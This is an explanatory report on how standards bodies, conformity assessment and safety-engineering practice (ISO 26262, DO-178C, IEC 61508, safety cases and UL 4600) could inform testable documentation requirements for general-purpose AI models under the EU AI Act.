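# Standards bodies and testable documentation requirements for general-purpose AI models

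## Standards, audits and model documentation: the background

A standards body is an organisation that publishes agreed technical documents, for example on how to test a car's brakes or what records a factory should keep. The best-known international ones are ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), whose members are national standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe. Some industries have their own bodies, such as RTCA for aviation electronics and SAE for cars and aircraft. Committees of experts, mostly from companies, public agencies and universities, draft the documents.

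In aviation, cars and industrial control, standards have long specified what manufacturers must document about safety-critical products so that outsiders can check them. Developers of AI models now face a similar demand. A business that builds a product on another company's language model usually cannot see the training data or repeat the training, so it relies on documentation, the developer's written account of the model, the data behind it and the tests run on it. Regulators rely on the same account, at least at first.

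### How a voluntary document comes to bind

The ISO/IEC Directives (2021), which govern how ISO and IEC committees draft documents, define a standard as a document that is based on consensus, is approved by a recognised body and provides rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, and it need not be unanimous.

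Unlike a law, a standard is not binding by itself, as the Directives explicitly state. They also forbid drafters to include legal or contractual requirements. Any obligation to follow a standard has to come from a statute or contract that refers to it.

The simpler way to make a standard binding is by contract. A buyer can require the supplier to conform to a named standard, and a supplier who departs from it breaks the agreement. When the buyer is a government, such a requirement can apply to much of a market without new legislation. A legislature can also pass a statute that requires conformity to a named standard.

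The European Union mostly uses a third arrangement, the harmonised standard, and the European Commission describes the procedure in its published answers on AI standards. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that identifies the legal provisions the standard should cover. For AI, JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, then drafts the text. An annex maps the clauses of the standard to the provisions of the law. According to *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026), consultants appointed by the Commission scrutinise that mapping before the national bodies vote. If the Commission is satisfied with the finished text, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means that the law treats its product as compliant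 and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. A company can ignore the standard, but it must then make its own case that its product complies.

The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, sets duties for AI systems based on their risk and for general-purpose AI models based on their capabilities. Independent experts drew up a voluntary Code of Practice to accompany the Act, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that developers who sign the Code can show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models by adhering to it.

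The first standard to support the AI Act gained legal effect through its official citation, without needing any change to its text. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July 2026. The standard covers quality management, meaning the internal procedures of an organisation that provides AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, following the Commission's decision in the Official Journal. For about eleven weeks, then, companies could buy and follow the standard without gaining a presumption of conformity.

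No equivalent exists for general-purpose models. Tristan Marcelin's European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) notes that the Commission had not yet requested one. The Commission instead points developers to the Code of Practice, which it presents as comparable to a harmonised standard, but the Code carries no presumption of conformity. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission to be more open about how the standards bodies draft AI standards.

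### Requirements and recommendations

Standards use a small set of verbs with fixed meanings. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a company has to meet to claim conformity with the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, which the committee thinks particularly suitable but a company can leave out and still conform. "May" gives permission, and "can" expresses a possibility. ISO/IEC reserve "must" for constraints that come from outside the standard, such as a national law or a law of nature, so it does not create a requirement of the standard itself.

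Suppose a documentation standard contained these two provisions:

- The developer shall state the date of the most recent item in the training data.
- The developer should describe known gaps in the training data.

A developer can claim conformity without disclosing gaps in the training data, but not without giving the date. A reader who skims a long standard and sees "gaps in the training data" among its contents may therefore think it requires more than it does.

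The Directives define a requirement as conveying objectively verifiable criteria. This is close to the meaning of "testable" in this field, where competent assessors with the same evidence should reach the same verdict. Using the verb "shall" is not enough to make a requirement testable. For example, two careful assessors could disagree about every document they check against the requirement "The developer shall describe the training data adequately."

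### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the subject, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, and adds that the outcome can be negative. The object of assessment can be a physical product, a process, an organisation, a set of data or a claim, so both a training dataset and a sentence in a developer's documentation can be assessed.

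Conformity assessment includes several activities, among them testing and auditing. Testing means determining a characteristic of the object by following a set procedure. Auditing means gathering information about the object and evaluating objectively how far it meets requirements that existed before the audit started. An outsider who forms an opinion of a developer's documents without a prior list of requirements may be doing something useful, but it is not an audit under these definitions.

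ISO/IEC also distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim about the past is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. In model documentation, a statement such as "We removed these websites from the training data" calls for verification, and there should be records that support it. "This model is suitable for summarising medical notes" calls for validation, which is harder and more open-ended.

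The vocabulary sorts assessments by the assessor's relation to the object.

**The developer** can assess its own work, which is called first-party assessment. It has the best access to the evidence but also the most obvious reason to be lenient. An assessment by an outside consultant is still first-party if the consultant acts on the developer's behalf and under its control. This matters when an AI company announces that external experts have examined a model, because the company may not disclose who decided what the experts could see and publish.

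In second-party assessment, a customer assesses the developer. A bank that wants to use a language model might send the developer a questionnaire or negotiate a right to inspect records. What the bank learns depends on its bargaining power, and a small firm that buys access through a website has very little.

In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the developer and has no interest as a user of the product. Certification companies work this way, and accreditation bodies in turn assess the certifiers. The developer commonly pays the certifier's fee, so independence in practice depends more on rules about control and conflicts of interest than on who pays.

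A public authority fits the scheme awkwardly. The vocabulary lists regulators and government purchasing organisations as examples of second parties because they represent the interests of users. But a regulator, unlike a customer, can have legal power to compel better answers. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, is the regulator for general-purpose models in the EU. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

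### What a general-purpose model is

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems and applications. Large language models are the typical example. The "provider" is the company or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether free or for a fee.

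A definition like that is hard to apply because "a wide range" of tasks is imprecise. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that no one can list the tasks in advance, and instead use training compute, measured as the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that went into training. The Commission's indicative criterion is that training compute exceeds 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

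Compute is convenient because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one figure. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that the model processes in training. By this rule a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. With 100 billion parameters, the same amount of text brings it to 10²⁵.

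The AI Act's other, higher threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, and the provider takes on further duties to assess and reduce that risk. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The guidelines specify the form of the compute estimate, which providers should give to two significant figures with a description of how they calculated it.

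Neither threshold is conclusive. The Commission considers a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP on a broad range of text likely to be general-purpose, but not one that used the same compute and can only transcribe speech or play chess. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

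Numerical thresholds also become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), reporting for the news service MLex in April, wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the systemic-risk threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it despite calls from experts and governments. The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability. It chose a criterion that is easy to check over one that would track capability more closely, and writers of documentation requirements repeatedly face the same choice.

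### How developers make one, and what there is to record

The developer first gathers text, code, images and other material from the web, from licensed collections and sometimes from its own users, then filters it and removes duplicates. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts missing or upcoming pieces of this material, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. Pre-training uses most of the data and usually most of the compute, and it produces the model's general abilities. To make those abilities useful to people, the developer then trains the model further on example answers, on people's ratings of its output, or on tasks that a computer can mark automatically. To release the model, the provider may give customers access over the internet through a programming interface, or may publish the parameters for anyone to download.

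| Stage | What a developer could record |
|---|---|
| Data collection | Sources, dates, licences, quantities, filtering rules |
| Pre-training | Model design, number of parameters, compute, hardware, energy |
| Later training | Origin of the examples and ratings, methods, changes in behaviour |
| Testing | Tests, settings, model version, scores |
| Release | Date, version, means of access, licence, permitted uses |

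The stages are hard to separate in practice. Developers go on training models after release, compress them, merge them, or use one to train another, and it is not obvious when an altered model becomes a new one that needs its own documents. The European Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to the model. The provider has to keep the documentation that the Act requires up to date throughout. If another company modifies the model, that company may become a provider itself.

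### Datasheets and model cards

The practice of documenting models and datasets in a set format began with researchers. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated *Datasheets for Datasets*. They took the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing their characteristics and recommended use, and noted that machine learning had no equivalent for datasets. Their datasheet is a list of questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains and what is missing, how they collected it, whether the people in it consented, what nobody should use it for, and who will maintain it.

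Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, followed in 2019 with *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended uses, the data used for training and evaluation, and test results. Mitchell and her colleagues wanted the results broken down by group, because a face-analysis model with a good average score could still perform poorly on, say, older women. Developers widely adopted the name. It now covers documents ranging from a few lines on a download page to reports of more than a hundred pages, which some companies call system cards.

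"Datasheets for Datasets" and "Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed good practice, but neither set up an assessor or a pass mark. Dataset creators adapt the open-ended datasheet questions to their own case. This suits a tool meant to make people reflect on their work, but it is much less suitable for an audit, because two honest teams could answer the same question at very different lengths and both would have answered it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

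A standard would have to supply what these formats left out: fixed fields, provisions that use "shall", and evidence that someone else can examine. Bisconti and Galisai point out that standardisation presupposes stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results, and that no such methods exist yet for much of AI evaluation. Some parts of a model's documentation do not depend on such methods. For example, the date on which the developer ran a test is not in dispute, even though experts disagree about whether the score shows that the model is safe. The practical question is which documentation duties can be checked now, and by whom.

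## How safety engineering turns a goal into auditable requirements

The safety standards for brakes, autopilots and factory controls follow roughly the same sequence. Engineers start from a broad safety goal and work out which failures could hurt someone, a step known as hazard analysis. They grade each hazard, which determines how much evidence they have to produce, and write requirements that would prevent it or limit the harm. Along the way they record which requirements address each hazard and which tests cover each requirement. An auditor uses these links, known as traceability, to get from a claim to the evidence for it.

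ISO 26262 applies this sequence to road vehicles, RTCA's DO-178C to aircraft software, and IEC 61508 to industrial control systems.

### Grading a hazard

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. Engineers cannot test a car against that definition, so they have to break it down. They begin by defining the "item", which *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes as the system, or group of systems, that performs a vehicle function and to which the standard will apply.

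Suppose the item is an electronic braking system that can brake without the driver, for example to avoid a pedestrian. The engineers list its possible malfunctions, such as no braking, weak braking, or full braking that nobody requested. They then combine each malfunction with driving situations, because full braking has different consequences in a car park and on a motorway. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), they have to assess the item as if it had no internal safety mechanisms. Otherwise they could give a hazard a low grade because of a safeguard that the low grade would then no longer require.

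Take full braking at motorway speed with another car close behind. The engineers rate this event on scales that *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) sets out:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). A rear-end collision at this speed can kill, so the rating is S3.
- Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently) and measures how often cars are in the situation. Motorway traffic is routine, which gives E4.
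- Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and measures whether an average driver with standard training could avoid the harm. There is almost no time to react, so the engineers choose C3.

The three ratings together give the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. ISO 26262 prints the result as a table, but simple addition reproduces it:

S + E + C = 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, which is ASIL D

A sum of 9 gives ASIL C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Events with a lower sum, or with a zero on any scale, get no ASIL, and the manufacturer's ordinary quality management covers them. Of the 36 combinations without a zero, one gives ASIL D, three give C, six give B and eight give A. The other half need no special safety measures.

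The arithmetic is objective, but the ratings are partly a matter of judgement. If the engineers believed that most drivers could cope with the sudden braking, perhaps because it lasted only a moment, they would choose C2 and the grade would drop to ASIL C. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists some types of unwanted braking under ASIL D and others under ASIL C. Engineers can look up typical exposure values in a catalogue from the German Association of the Automotive Industry, and they can use tables that relate speeds and collision types to severity. Controllability depends more on the opinion of experienced test drivers, with some statistical support. ISO 26262 requires conservative ratings. An assessor can check that each rating has a documented reason and that the engineers read the table correctly, but two competent assessors could still disagree about whether to choose C2 or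 C3.

### From a safety goal to a test record

For each hazardous event with an ASIL, the engineers write a safety goal, and they derive all further requirements from these goals. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the requirements inherit the goal's grade. An imaginary manufacturer's records for the braking example might contain the following:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazardous event | Full braking without a request, on a motorway, with a car close behind: S3, E4, C3 |
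| Safety goal, ASIL D | The car shall not brake harder than 3 m/s² unless the driver or the emergency-braking function requests it |
| System requirement, ASIL D | The brake controller shall carry out a hard-braking request only while two separately computed copies of the request agree |
| Software requirement, ASIL D | If the two copies differ by more than 5% for 20 milliseconds, the software shall cancel the request within a further 10 milliseconds |
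| Code | Module name, version, author, reviewer |
| Test case | Supply two copies that differ by 6%; the request must be zero after at most 30 milliseconds |
| Test record | Date, software version, test equipment, engineer, measured time of 27 milliseconds, pass |

By the last row, the phrase "unreasonable risk" has become a comparison of two numbers, 27 and 30, on which every assessor will agree. This loses some of the original meaning, because the test shows that the software cancels a faulty request in time to meet the requirement, but not that 30 milliseconds is short enough to prevent a crash. Someone has to justify that figure separately, for instance with trials in a real car.

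Traceability has to work in both directions. An auditor can pick any hazard in the table and check that its links lead down to a passed test. The auditor can also pick a piece of code and trace it up to the requirement it serves. Code that serves no requirement is suspicious, because nobody has considered what it might do. When engineers change something, such as relaxing the 5% tolerance to 8%, they can also use the links to see which tests they have to repeat and which safety goal they may have weakened.

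The ASIL also affects how engineers work. ISO 26262 contains tables that rate methods at each level as highly recommended ("++"), recommended ("+"), or having no recommendation for or against them ("o"). In one table, on handling errors in the software architecture, the only method highly recommended at ASIL C is graceful degradation (falling back to a reduced mode of operation). At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended.

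In most standards, a company can leave out a recommendation and still conform. IEC 61508 is stricter. Graydon explains in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic* that developers who use it must carry out the highly recommended activities or justify their refusal to a safety assessor, and that ISO 26262 works in much the same way. Engineers can therefore use a better method than the committee knew about, but they have to put their argument for it on record.

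### Levels, objectives and audits in aviation

RTCA published DO-178C in 2011 as a light revision of the 1992 DO-178B. Aviation authorities accept it as one way to show that software meets the regulations, and a manufacturer can propose another. In its guidance *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) tells applicants who choose DO-178C to satisfy every objective for their software's level and to produce the associated records.

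The hazard analysis takes place before DO-178C comes into use. As LDRA's *DO 178C Technical Briefing* describes, engineers follow a separate document, SAE's ARP4754B, to work out how the failure of each function would affect the aircraft and the people in it. The level depends mainly on the severity of that effect, without separate scores for exposure and controllability. Rapita Systems, a supplier of software-testing tools, gives these counts:

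| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

"With independence" means that someone other than the person who produced the work has to check it. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires an independent check for twelve more. Published counts of these objectives vary. A typical objective is to review the high-level software requirements and check that they satisfy the system's functional, performance and safety requirements.

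Other objectives concern structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests execute. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, run them, and record which parts of the code ran. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the decision's result.

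For example, suppose the software should raise the ground spoilers, panels on the wings that help an aircraft slow down after landing, if there is weight on both the left and right wheels. A single test with weight on both sides executes the statement. A second test with no weight on either side covers the other outcome, in which the spoilers stay down. For MC/DC, the engineers need three tests, with weight on both sides, on the left only and on the right only. Comparing the first result with each of the others shows that each sensor can change the outcome on its own.

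A requirement much like this one contributed to an Airbus A320 overrunning the runway in Warsaw in 1993. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, report that the spoilers and thrust reversers deployed late because the software had to wait until both main landing gear struts indicated weight. The software worked as specified, and all three tests in the example would have passed, because structural coverage can reveal untested code but can't reveal that a requirement is dangerous.

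In the United States, auditors acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) typically review a project at four stages. They first review the plans, while the developer can still easily change its methods. During development, they sample requirements, designs and code and trace the links between them. They later examine test cases, results and coverage. Finally, they check the exact version that will fly, its known problems and a closing report called the Software Accomplishment Summary. The FAA delegates part of this work to the manufacturers' own engineers, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

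According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), DO-178C has the developer generate the evidence and the evaluators check it. Early audits matter because some of this evidence cannot be created later. If nobody recorded who reviewed a requirement in March, an auditor in December cannot establish that the review was independent.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

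IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For a safety function that operates continuously or often, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the ranges together with the hours of failure-free operation that, according to an annex of the standard, would support a claim to each level with 95% confidence:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed |
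|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion |

Functions that seldom have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, have different ranges, which give the probability of failure each time they are needed. This probability is between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ for SIL 1 and falls to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ for SIL 4.

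The hours follow from a short calculation. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

P = e^(−λt)

To rule out a failure rate of λ with 95% confidence, engineers need a failure-free run long enough that a system with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of completing it. Setting P to 0.05 gives t = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, t is about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years for one unit and 34 years for 10,000 units running day and night. The annex uses the stricter end of each range, but even at the less strict end of SIL 4, one unit would need about 34,000 years.

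In practice, testing is even harder, because a single failure invalidates the run. A change to the software also does, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier data. The test conditions must also match real use. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run perfectly for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day.

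Experts disagree about whether failure rates make sense for software. A program with a bug fails every time the same circumstances recur, so the bug is not random. Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood reply that nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, and that statistics can describe this uncertainty. Daniels and Tudor object that the usual models assume the same probability of success on every run, although most programs store information from earlier runs and operate in changing surroundings. The dispute matters a great deal for claims based on a product's past record, but less for testing before release. Littlewood himself concluded with Lorenzo Strigini in 1993 that nobody could confirm ultra-high reliability until a product had seen a very great deal of use.

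DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software and warns against inferring one from the software level. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for functions such as flight control applies to the system as a whole. For the software in that system, the authorities verify that the developer has met the objectives for the software's level. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for certifying AI, cites the 10⁻⁹ limit as proof that verifiable numerical thresholds are possible for highly complex systems, but this overstates what aviation does for software.

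Safety integrity levels (SILs) began as a similar substitute for measurement. SCSC Newsletter's *Software SILs* traces the idea to Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which introduced it because people thought probabilities could not describe design faults in software. IEC 61508 later added the failure-rate ranges. A SIL therefore specifies both how reliable a safety function needs to be and which development methods the engineers should use. The standard connects the two, but a developer who has used the SIL 4 methods has not measured a SIL 4 failure rate. Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, complains that standards derive the levels differently and that none explains them satisfactorily, so companies often misapply them.

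### Evidence about the product and evidence about the process

In the braking example, the measured 27 milliseconds is evidence about the product. A coverage report is also partly evidence about the product, because it shows which parts of the code the tests reached. The approved plan, the reviewer's name and the version history are evidence about the process. The traceability links connect the two kinds of evidence. A full set of links shows that the engineers dealt with every hazard on their list, but it cannot show that the list was complete.

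Most of DO-178C's requirements concern the process and its records. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a report for NASA, Graydon and Holloway (2015) point out that none of the standard's objectives directly measures how the software contributes to safety, or even whether it is correct. The objectives concern things an assessor can establish, such as whether someone reviewed the requirements or whether the tests reached the specified coverage. Assessors use these as indirect signs of a safe product.

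It makes sense to rely on process evidence because it exists before the first accident and an auditor can check it without repeating years of work. Auditors are also more likely to agree on whether a review took place than on whether a system is safe. But a developer can hold every required review and still miss the important problem. In *Software Safety* (2001), McDermid, a software safety researcher at the University of York, discussed relying more on evidence about the product itself as an alternative. Some standards now require a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

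Correct software can also be unsafe, as the Warsaw accident showed. DO-178C leaves safety analysis to other documents and concentrates on whether software meets its requirements. ISO 26262 includes a hazard analysis, but only for failures of the systems a manufacturer has decided to build. Graydon and Holloway use electronic stability control as an example. The standard covers how a manufacturer designs it but not the decision whether to fit it at all, which may affect safety more.

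### Do these standards make products safer?

There is little evidence that risk varies with the level of rigour in the way safety standards assume, considering how much depends on that assumption. McDermid examined the assumption in a 2001 paper. In the same year, McDermid and David Pumfrey presented a conference paper called "Software Safety: Why Is There No Consensus?". In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014), McDermid cites the conference paper for the significant differences between published standards and attributes them largely to how standards are developed. They emerge from a social process, do not reflect what any company does, and leave a great deal to interpretation.

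The most direct data on levels come from static analysis, in which a tool examines code without running it. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, quotes a 2003 article in which Andy German reported no significant difference in anomaly rates between level A and level B software in the avionics of the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. This is some evidence against the system of levels, but weak evidence against the standard as a whole. Levels A and B share nearly all their objectives, so their code should be similar, and many of these anomalies have no effect on safety. Comparing levels A and D would be more informative.

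Graydon and Holloway, whose report came out of a 2014 workshop on how to find better evidence, could not find an agreed definition of what it means for such a standard to "work". It might reduce uncertainty about a product, prevent particular mistakes, keep incompetent developers out of the market, or give certifiers the leverage to demand improvements. Several participants thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards. If so, an industry that uses a standard could owe its good safety record to careful people rather than to the standard. Holloway and Johnson write in *Reducing Our Ignorance* that one can probably find respected experts who would place no confidence in conformity with a given standard, and equally respected ones who would consider it proof beyond reasonable doubt.

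The main reply is the safety record of passenger aircraft. Daniels wrote in 2014 that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that investigators had never attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to a software failure. Daniels found this "comforting and surprising" but also worrying, because nobody knew which parts of the standard were responsible, so a company trying to save money might drop a part that mattered. By 2022, with some 27,000 jets in service, Daniels and Tudor were more confident, arguing that nearly thirty years of experience had shown the objectives of DO-178B and DO-178C to be sufficient.

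They count only accidents in which software failed to implement its requirements correctly, and they find none. They also describe several accidents in which the software correctly implemented flawed requirements, including the Warsaw accident, the 2007 runway overrun of another A320 in São Paulo, and the two 737 MAX crashes. The record is good evidence that aviation's methods produce software that matches its specification, but it doesn't show how much of this is due to DO-178C and how much to experienced engineers, cautious companies and pilots who can take over when automation fails.

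Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, made a rare attempt to check the numbers for railways. European railway standards associate SIL 4 with 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ unsafe failures per hour, a figure that Short says was based on expert opinion when the committees adopted it. Short estimated the operating hours of SIL 4 signalling equipment from the numbers of units installed, mostly assuming steady growth over the years, and reached about 710 million hours with no known accidents. Assuming one accident, to be cautious, gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. But most unsafe failures do not lead to accidents, so Short estimated how many failures one accident might represent, using British data on trains that passed a stop signal. Those data showed roughly one accident for every 500 dangerous incidents.

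If there are between 100 and 1,000 failures per accident, the implied rate is 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is only the SIL 2 range, but Short had no figures for much of the equipment in use. Adding guesses for some of that equipment, which Short thought conservative, brings the estimate to 10⁻⁸, at the edge of SIL 4. The available data neither confirm nor refute the experts' opinion, and suppliers and railway operators hold most of the records that could settle it.

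Smaller experiments would be easier. McDermid proposed testing whether the higher levels of a standard remove more uncertainty than the lower ones, first by expert review and later with company data. He guessed that the railway software standard EN 50128 would fail. Short observes that this standard prescribes the same software methods for SIL 3 and SIL 4. Daniels suggested verifying existing open-source software to successive DO-178B levels to see how many more defects are found at each level. Researchers can also test individual techniques. In a 2018 trial at the University of Warwick, human reviewers and two software tools all found the 48 errors that the organisers had planted in automotive designs. The tool based on mathematical proof, which Tudor's company makes, was 60 to 80% faster and also found an error that nobody had planted. The trial could not show whether a whole standard works.

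Standards bodies put these requirements into force because experts considered them good practice, not because anyone had measured their effect. A committee can likewise write auditable requirements for AI documentation without first settling how to measure safety, but auditors can check a useless requirement just as easily as a useful one.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

The procedure depends on a stated use. The engineers could rate unintended braking because they knew they were assessing a car's brakes and had a catalogue of driving situations. A general-purpose model has no such catalogue. The same model may summarise a contract, advise a patient and write software, and its provider often cannot see how people use its answers. A false statement could be harmless in one use and fatal in another, so no single severity rating fits it.

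A company that builds a specific product on the model, such as a hospital supplier, can state the product's use and analyse its hazards, but it usually lacks evidence about how the developer trained the model. Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose that general AI standards specify methods and the structure of the evidence, while standards for a particular sector, such as medicine or rail, set the acceptable error rates.

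Engineers also need to know the hazards. Developers of general-purpose models can list many, including false information and help with cyberattacks, but they keep discovering new abilities after training and have little basis for estimating exposure. Controllability is even harder to estimate. ISO 26262 defines it in terms of an average driver with standard training, a definition that already fits driverless cars poorly because nobody is at the wheel. The users of a language model range from specialists to children, and some try to make it misbehave.

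The design must also be stable, and general-purpose AI models only partly meet this condition. A model version with fixed parameters is as definite as a version of brake software, and a developer can record exactly which version it tested. But providers often release new versions, and even a fixed version can give different answers to the same question. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation, rather than as identical output.

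More fundamentally, no part of a neural network implements "do not give dangerous medical advice" in the way that specific lines of the brake code cancel a faulty request, because training distributes behaviour over billions of parameters. Structural coverage does not help either. The code that runs a neural network is short and has few decisions, so a handful of tests could exercise all of it and reveal almost nothing about the model's behaviour. DO-178C depends on tracing requirements through the design to the code, and for a neural network that trace stops at the model.

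Tracing a claim to its evidence can still work for the records around the model. Suppose a developer claims to have removed a list of websites from the training data. An auditor could follow that claim to the filter settings, then to the log of the filtering run, and then to a sample of the remaining data, without grading a hazard or understanding the network. As in aviation, the developer has to save the settings and the log when the filter runs, because it may be unable to reconstruct them later.

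Without a hazard grade, though, nobody can derive how thorough that check should be. In a car, ASIL D justifies more expensive evidence than ASIL A. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP similarly places extra duties on providers of the largest general-purpose models. The threshold is much easier to apply than a hazard analysis, but it grades the whole model regardless of how people use it.

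## Standards that ask for a safety argument

Sometimes a committee has to write a standard before engineers agree on how to show that a product is safe. It can then require the developer to argue that the product is safe, and leave the choice of methods open. The developer chooses its own tests but has to explain why they justify its conclusion. DO-178C, a standard for aviation software, instead specifies how much of the code the tests must reach.

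A safety case is the document that sets out the safety argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its first formal use to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases also came into use in British defence contracts. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software* (Menon, Hawkins and colleagues) describes a 2007 defence standard under which suppliers must argue, from several kinds of evidence, that a system is safe for a particular purpose and environment.

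### The parts of a safety case

Fratrik and Nneji (2020) explain each part of a safety case with a question. The claim answers "What does safe mean?", the argument answers "Why do we think it's safe?", and the evidence answers "Where's the data?" A good safety case also states its assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the argument to work.

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle on a university campus at up to 20 km/h. Part of its safety case might look like this:

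| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle will stop before it hits a pedestrian in its path |
| Argument | The shuttle needs 8 metres to stop from 20 km/h, and its sensors detect pedestrians at least 15 metres away |
| Evidence | Brake tests, and 3,000 staged encounters in which the sensors detected every pedestrian at 15 metres or more |
| Assumptions | The ground is dry, people on campus resemble those in the tests, and nobody steps out less than 8 metres ahead |

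An assessor can challenge every row. The evidence is the easiest to check, because the assessor can see whether the company has records of 3,000 encounters and whether the software version in those records matches the one in the shuttle.

A record of 3,000 encounters without a miss rules out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 1 in 1,000, by the calculation that safety engineers use for failure-free hours. If 200 pedestrians a day cross the shuttle's path, it could still miss one every five days on average. The company would have to strengthen its argument by adding a second, independent sensor, or make a weaker claim.

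The assessor could also ask about wet leaves. If the leaves halved the braking force, the shuttle would need about 13 metres to stop, and the margin would fall from 7 metres to 2. The people in the tests may all have been upright adults, although the campus also has wheelchair users and visiting children.

Finally, the claim is narrower than it looks, because its assumptions exclude a person stepping out from behind a parked van 5 metres ahead. The company has to say how often this will happen and why the remaining risk is acceptable. No calculation can settle what is acceptable, and two competent assessors could read the same file and disagree.

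### UL 4600

The best-developed standard of this type for autonomous products is UL 4600, which the American standards body Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published in April 2020. At the time, the industry had not settled on a technology or a way of testing it. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're standardizing the safety case." UL states that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable levels of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that this leaves whoever creates the safety case to define what "safe" means.

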